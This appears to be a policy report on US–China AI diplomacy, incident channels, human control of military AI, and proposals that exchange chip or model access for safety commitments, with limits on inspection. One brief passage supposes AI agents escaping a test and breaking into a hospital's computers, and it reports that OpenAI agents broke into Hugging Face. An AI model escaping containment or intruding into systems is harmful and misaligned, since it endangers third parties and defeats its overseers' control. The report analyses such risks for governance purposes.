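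The United States and China announced a broader arrangement when Xi visited Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange was due by November. They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Bessent had worked on the channel in talks before the summit, at which the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

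The fact sheet left the most important term undefined. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might see the traffic coming from American servers and suspect a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation and help the hospital contain the damage.

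The Chinese side would also have to believe the warning, since a government could describe a real attack as an accident. The American side might hesitate to send a warning, because details of how the agents escaped would reveal what they could do and how poorly the company had contained them. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents. Those warnings are easier to verify because other countries can detect a large release of radiation themselves, whereas an AI incident may leave no sign that a foreign government can recognise.

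A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel therefore needs named officials on both sides and agreed rules for when to use it. The White House has published neither.

Bessent reportedly said in November that the two governments would exchange testing practices and warn each other of serious incidents. Exchanging testing practices would go beyond the September wording, which provided only for an exchange of views, but it could mean only that each side explains how it tests its own models, without any joint testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

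### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026).

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included an agreement in those terms. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it, because Xi was making a proposal, he did not mention weapons, and "human control" could equally mean keeping a civilian model from acting against its developer's instructions. The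 Straits Times reported that the Chinese account also promised a plan for "strategic stability", and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts, so officials can quote it to each other. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but a Chinese official or a later American one could deny that Xi ever accepted it.

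The two halves of his description also differ. A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision would cover both a drone choosing a target and a computer routing supplies. A ban on autonomy in major actions would still allow it in smaller ones. "Involved" might mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that somebody wrote the machine's instructions beforehand. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban the weapons. In June, Trump ordered an update to the directive.

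Even a clear rule might not keep humans in charge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with a few seconds to approve each target is involved in the decision but has little chance to question it. Neither government could easily check how much time the other's officers had.

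### How chips and the meaning of safety affect the talks

The talks continued after the November chip rule, but the rule made the American side harder to trust. The Treasury Department, which led the work on the incident channel, had also helped draft the rule, and Bessent told CNBC after the summit that restrictions on advanced chips would continue. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told the Straits Times that Democrats in the new Congress were likely to press for stricter chip controls in 2027. China therefore has to consider what the next Congress might do as well as what Trump promises.

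According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts doubt that the United States can be proposing safety cooperation for mutual benefit while trying to hold back China's computing power. Some believe the United States offers mutual limits when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. This is hard to test with so few cases, but the belief affects negotiations. If Chinese officials hold it, an American offer of talks looks to them like a sign that China is catching up, which makes waiting more attractive.

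The distrust is greatest over testing. To verify a serious limit on a model, inspectors would need its weights, code and perhaps training data. Some Chinese experts fear that joint tests would let American intelligence collect secrets from Chinese companies, and American companies would presumably have the same worry about Chinese inspectors. If inspectors saw only a model's answers, the developer would reveal much less but could hide dangerous abilities more easily.

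The two sides' experts also mean different things by AI safety. In the unofficial exchanges, Chinese participants focused on existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules, companion chatbots and copyright in training data. The Americans worried mostly about catastrophic misuse and about models that deceive people or escape control. Many Chinese participants thought China had already built a fairly complete system of regulation, and asked why a country with no federal AI law should lead the discussion. The Americans replied that California had its own law and that existing federal rules also applied to AI.

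These are differences of emphasis. Chinese guidance discusses loss of control and biological weapons, and experts at the Brookings meeting saw the categories of the international AI safety reports appearing in Chinese law. The experts disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

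China also has a diplomatic reason for caution. It presents itself as a defender of the UN and of developing countries, and WAICO is part of that effort. A private arrangement with the United States on AI rules could look to developing countries like two powers deciding for everyone else.

### Whether the two governments agree on catastrophic risk

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers increasingly agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It also says agreement is growing on a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, testing before release, and prompt incident reports.

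The case for US–China cooperation is strong on biological and chemical weapons and on attacks by private groups. Neither government gains if a terrorist obtains a pathogen or shuts down a power grid, and Bessent's proposed protocol in May dealt with this danger. The case is weaker on manipulation, because the two governments take opposite approaches to political content and would disagree about which uses of a chatbot counted as manipulation. The White House accord that six American companies signed in September does not list manipulation among its threats.

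The evidence for common methods mixes laws with much weaker documents. The piece cites testing requirements from the Shanghai AI Lab and G42, but these are policies that a laboratory and a company set for themselves. Its main American examples are a draft bill and a voluntary framework that does not directly mention testing. It proposes a deadline of about 72 hours for incident reports, which is close to New York's, but California normally allows 15 days. Similar numbers in different documents do not necessarily mean that governments want a common rule, since officials often copy one another's drafts.

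Shared fear of cyberattacks can push the two governments apart, because each sees the other as a likely attacker. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing the risk of American surveillance. The State Department told its embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models. Both governments would agree that AI makes hacking more dangerous, and both responded by discouraging use of the other's models. MacCarthy suggests that the dialogue begin with exchanging information about risks and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement. The two governments announced something close to this in September.

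By late November, the published American commitments consisted of a dialogue and a channel. The evidence for the protocol on terrorists and the understanding on military decisions came from Bessent's interviews. The Chinese account included Xi's call for human control, but he attached no limit or test to it.

Neither government has offered to restrict the training of more capable models or to give up its own cyber operations, where a better model is an advantage. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. On military use, his June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A warning channel leaves both sides free to compete in all these areas, but makes it less likely that an accident during that competition will start a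 conflict.

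## Proposals to exchange access for safety commitments

Several researchers have proposed exchanging access to AI for safety commitments. A supplier state would guarantee chips, cloud time or the use of models, and in return a dependent state would adopt safety rules and let outsiders check that it follows them. Neither Pax Silica nor the World AI Cooperation Organization offers its members chips in return for testing AI models. As the earlier issue-linkage example showed, such a deal can benefit both governments while tempting each to cheat. Governments have made one large bargain of this kind, over nuclear technology.

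### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) traces the later treaties and institutions to that speech. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Treaty members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that had the technology promised to help them develop it. All members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

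An inspected state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, seal it, film the storage sites and compare what they find with the records. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, before anyone could turn it into a bomb.

About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only four countries besides the five recognised powers have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, since many members relied on American protection or never wanted one. Early inspections also had a serious gap, because inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its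 declared nuclear work. Governments agreed on wider inspection powers in 1997, but each state still chooses whether to accept them.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have complained that the nuclear powers never disarmed and that much of the promised help depended on voluntary donations. Suppliers also restricted sales of enrichment technology, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material. In 2008 they exempted India from their main trade restriction, although it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. This let India get civilian nuclear technology without accepting the full inspections required of members without weapons.

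AI chips are harder to control in this way than bomb material. O'Keefe points out that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same chip. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. A nuclear supplier also keeps more influence after the sale, because a reactor's owner needs new fuel every year or two, while a chip's owner mainly needs electricity.

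Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI performance, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1970. At the rate estimated earlier, a limit of 10²⁶ training operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ within two years to restrain the same level of performance.

### Four designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes making trade depend on certified safety rules, and O'Keefe proposes something similar. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries with frontier developers could share the gains with others. Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized countries jointly own a frontier AI project, while Woodward and Rogoyski call for guaranteed access to existing models.

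| Design | Parties | Exchange | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trade | States with certified AI rules and states seeking certification | Chips and export markets for common safety rules | International inspections and reviews by other members | Loss of certification, chips and markets |
| Benefit sharing | States with frontier developers; low- and middle-income countries | Compute, models or money for joining safety agreements | Monitoring, with the method left open | Loss of future benefits |
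| Joint project | Middle-sized countries with some AI capacity | Money, chips, data and staff for guaranteed use of shared models | Joint management, without specified inspections | None specified |
| Access guarantees | A supplier state, its companies and a dependent state | Continued access, with no specified safety duties in return | Published criteria and advance consultation | Remedies for the customer, with no amount specified |

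### Trade with certified countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries' rules and leave national regulators to oversee individual companies. A few governments would agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether each country had suitable laws and enforced them. Certified countries would not export specialised chips to uncertified ones or import goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains.

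The plan borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for preventing money laundering. Governments review one another's laws, and the task force publishes a list of countries that fall short. Banks become more cautious about customers in the listed countries, which gives those countries' governments a reason to change their laws even though the task force cannot fine anyone.

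Of the two trade bans, the import ban would be much harder to enforce. Officials already license chip exports and could add certification to the license conditions. The import ban would give a country with no interest in advanced chips a reason to join, but customs officers can't tell whether a car's designers used an uncertified model. In its summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so certification would not cover some of the uses that rival governments fear most.

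O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member countries commit to regulating dangerous frontier models, sharing the benefits of safe ones, and keeping high-risk models and the hardware for them away from non-members. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, while the export controls would stop non-members from undercutting it. The shared rules would apply only to models that could contribute to a global catastrophe, and each member would implement them through its own laws. International experts and other members would check compliance, and members could expel a government that broke the rules, which would then lose access to frontier hardware and software.

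*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would bar states without certified national rules from importing advanced chips. These rules could require risk assessments, official approval before certain steps and reports on how companies use data centres.

The US Commerce Department would first have to let an international certificate influence its licensing decisions, although the White House rejects global governance of AI. The United States might also fail the certification test, because its federal tests of frontier models are voluntary. The EU would probably qualify sooner, but it has little hardware to withhold apart from ASML's machines.

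A milder version would leave out the international organisation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India and Poland, and using chips to make deals with countries that could side with either power. It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets. Washington's agreements with the Gulf states resemble this approach, although they require protection of hardware and do not require tests of models.

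### Sharing benefits with countries that build no frontier models

Dennis and colleagues identify three things a supplier could share: the means of developing AI (such as compute, data and training), the use of finished models, and some of the money made from AI. They suggest making these benefits depend on joining safety agreements, because a government may otherwise ignore common standards or fear that those standards will hold back its own industry.

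There are precedents for paying countries to join international agreements. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Nagoya Protocol as roughly a payment for genetic resources.

Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, countries rich in plants and animals give foreign companies access to genetic resources they want and receive part of the benefit. A country without frontier AI developers has less to offer in exchange for compute. It can police its data centres, stop chips from reaching prohibited buyers and report incidents, but a supplier may value these services less than a large supply of compute.

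Ordinary access to models is also a weak incentive, because most countries already have it. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were unavailable in only a few UN member states. Governments are more likely to make concessions for things the market does not provide, such as affordable computing capacity or protection against suddenly losing access.

Sharing could also make competition between countries safer. If a government expects a share of the gains even when a rival builds the best model, it has less reason to neglect safety in order to win. But Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing the technology itself can bring a lagging country close enough to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money or finished services carries less of this risk than sharing training methods. Dennis and colleagues recommend that governments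 that want to act now pay for basic digital infrastructure and for applications that serve development goals.

Past offers have been small. In 2024 an American partnership pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. If all of it were spent on chips at $35,000 each, it would buy about 2,900 for all those countries combined.

The United States would again have to move first, because it has jurisdiction over most of the companies whose profits and closed models could be shared. Congress would have to provide the money or require the companies to contribute. China already offers training places, and its companies publish models, but the Chinese government would have to start asking for safety commitments in return.

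### A frontier project with several owners

Abecassis and colleagues propose a project whose members would pool money, chips, data and researchers, and receive guaranteed, cheap access to the resulting models. Licensing rights could depend on what each member contributed. The members would commit to responsible development and oversee the managers running the project day to day. They would also own the models, which would give them more control than a promise from a foreign supplier.

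The main difficulty is cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure is roughly what the EU plans to spend on all its gigafactories. Abecassis and colleagues reply that better methods could make up for some of the missing hardware, and that the work would leave members with skills and data even if it never reached the frontier.

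They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The project might try to recruit these researchers, but some now work for American companies, so the figure doesn't show how many would join.

The blueprint acknowledges in its notes that joint ownership would not remove the dependence on American chips. It would not guarantee safe models either. Members could inspect shared facilities more easily than a rival's laboratory, but those that had paid billions might press for an early release. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members' different interests would make it harder to withhold the technology from everyone else. Those differences could also make it harder for members to agree on a delay.

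Other researchers propose different owners. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a project created by treaty that would share its benefits and run security checks on its researchers. Belfield proposes that the United States lead a project with allies and private companies, which would make chips easier to obtain but leave the allies more dependent on the United States. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a body that could also acquire existing models and adapt them for countries that the market serves poorly. This would cost much less than training frontier models.

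France would probably have to be the first country to change its position on the middle-powers project. It has chips, researchers and a national developer, Mistral, whose interests it defended during the negotiations over the AI Act. A joint project would compete with Mistral for public money, hardware and staff. If France insisted on a national champion, Germany and others would have less reason to pay for the shared project.

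### Contracts that guarantee access

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend contracts that give customers notice and time to move to another model. They also want governments to negotiate standing assurances like those that protect supplies of energy and defence equipment. The supplier state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners in advance, make exceptions for allies and provide remedies if it broke these commitments. Export packages could include a right to buy a replacement.

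The proposals do not specify how much notice should be given before access is suspended. US officials would find any delay hard to accept if they thought a model was about to enable a serious attack. An agreement could allow immediate suspension in an emergency while keeping access for named hospitals, cyber agencies and other essential users.

Compensation would also make the promise more valuable. In the earlier example, access was worth 3 to the dependent state, its duties cost 2, and p was the chance of withdrawal. If the supplier paid R after withdrawing access, the dependent state's expected gain would be:

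3(1 − p) + Rp − 2

Without compensation, the state gains only if p is below one third. A payment of 1 raises that limit to one half, and a payment of 2 covers the whole cost of the duties. But a supplier government willing to break an access agreement might also refuse to pay, so money deposited with a third party beforehand would be more convincing.

Suppliers would probably want safety commitments in return for access. A dependent state could promise to check who uses the most capable models, protect those users' accounts and report misuse promptly. A government can make these commitments even if its country has no frontier developers.

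The US Commerce Department would have to change position first, by publishing criteria and accepting limits on how quickly it can act. Dependent states have some bargaining power, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and need Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. The revocation of access in June 2026 shows, however, that commercial interests do not always prevail.

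### What inspectors can check today

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count its chips and compare serial numbers with sales records. If the chips have suitable software, inspectors can also check their approximate location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Such checks could support the chip-location bills in Congress, but they do not show who is using the chips or for what.

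Large data centres are difficult to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and satellite images can show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Electricity records can help confirm how much of the site is running. A site with 10,000 chips is less distinctive, so inspectors would need records or a visit to identify it.

Chip counts also help inspectors check declared training runs. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Even at their full 16-bit speed, which real training runs do not reach, they would need nearly four months. Using 8-bit numbers could halve that time. Inspectors who know when the chips arrived can therefore check whether a developer's reported total is plausible, but they still need the developer's logs to establish how much compute a particular model used.

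### What they cannot check reliably

Inspectors cannot tell from a power meter whether chips are training a model, answering questions or forecasting the weather. They also cannot be sure that a developer has declared every run, especially if the developer uses chips in several countries. They cannot reliably confirm that nobody has kept a copy of a model's weights. Even tests that can find dangerous abilities cannot prove that a model has none.

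Treaty inspectors would often have less power than national regulators, who can demand company records and impose fines. Foreign inspectors need the host government's permission to enter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a domestic regulator and an international verification body need substantially different things from controls built into hardware.

Developers and governments will also want to protect trade and military secrets. O'Keefe describes early proposals for chips that could confirm how a developer had used them while revealing little else. Nobody yet knows how well these methods would withstand a government determined to defeat them, so an agreement that relied on them today would depend on unproven technology.

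Suppliers can also check compliance more easily than recipients can. A supplier that hosts a model can see much of what its customers do with it and can cut them off within minutes, but the customers cannot check whether the supplier has weakened the model or plans to withdraw it. A fair agreement would need inspections of the recipient's conduct and an independent record of the supplier's decisions.

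### Objections and replies

Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise could leave a dependent state worse off than no promise would have, because the state may have planned its services around the supply. Advance notice, compensation and locating chips in the dependent state would reduce the loss. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members of an agreement. None of these measures would stop a determined supplier from breaking its promise, so a government should not give up its fallback in return for a promise of access.

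Recipients may also call the terms technological colonialism. A supplier could require recipients to use only its cloud services or forbid them to develop competing models, and Dennis and colleagues say such conditions could stop a country from building its own capacity. Restrictive patent and licensing terms caused similar problems in projects under the Kyoto climate agreement. American policy advice gives the suspicion some basis, since CNAS (2025) recommended safeguards on Gulf data centres partly to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in AI compute.

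Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, place the debate within existing inequalities between countries. O'Keefe replies that recipients should lead in deciding which benefits they want and help draft the agreement from the beginning. It would also help to separate safety duties that protect other countries, such as reporting dangerous incidents, from commercial duties that mainly protect one company, such as having to buy its cloud services. Recipients would have more reason to trust the safety duties if suppliers accepted them too.

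Open-weight models weaken the incentive to join, because a government can download them without making any commitments. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that smuggling and more efficient methods make chips less useful for controlling AI development. But open models need hardware. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 connected chips for running Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A chip supplier therefore keeps some bargaining power, particularly with governments that want to serve many people, but less than it would have if no open models existed.

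The United States and China could also compete by asking for weaker safety commitments. Suppose an American offer is worth 3 to a dependent state and comes with duties that impose a burden of 2, while a Chinese offer is worth 2 and comes with no duties. The state gains 1 from the American offer and 2 from the Chinese one, so it chooses the Chinese offer even though the technology is less useful. To change that choice, the United States would have to more than halve the burden of its duties or make its offer worth more than 4. A minimum set of duties shared by both countries would prevent this competition from removing the most important ones. Biological weapons would be a sensible place to start, because both governments already recognise the danger.

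Providing more compute may spread risk. A recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips, and Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could give more people dangerous capabilities. Hosted models carry less of this risk, but the provider can cut off the recipient more easily.

One compromise is to supply a limited number of chips. The 2,400 H100s in the earlier public-service example could answer requests from half a million public employees, but at 40% of peak speed they would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A government could not train a frontier model on them, but it could still adapt an existing model for harmful purposes. Better training methods would also make the same chips more capable each year, so the supplier and recipient would have to review the limit regularly.
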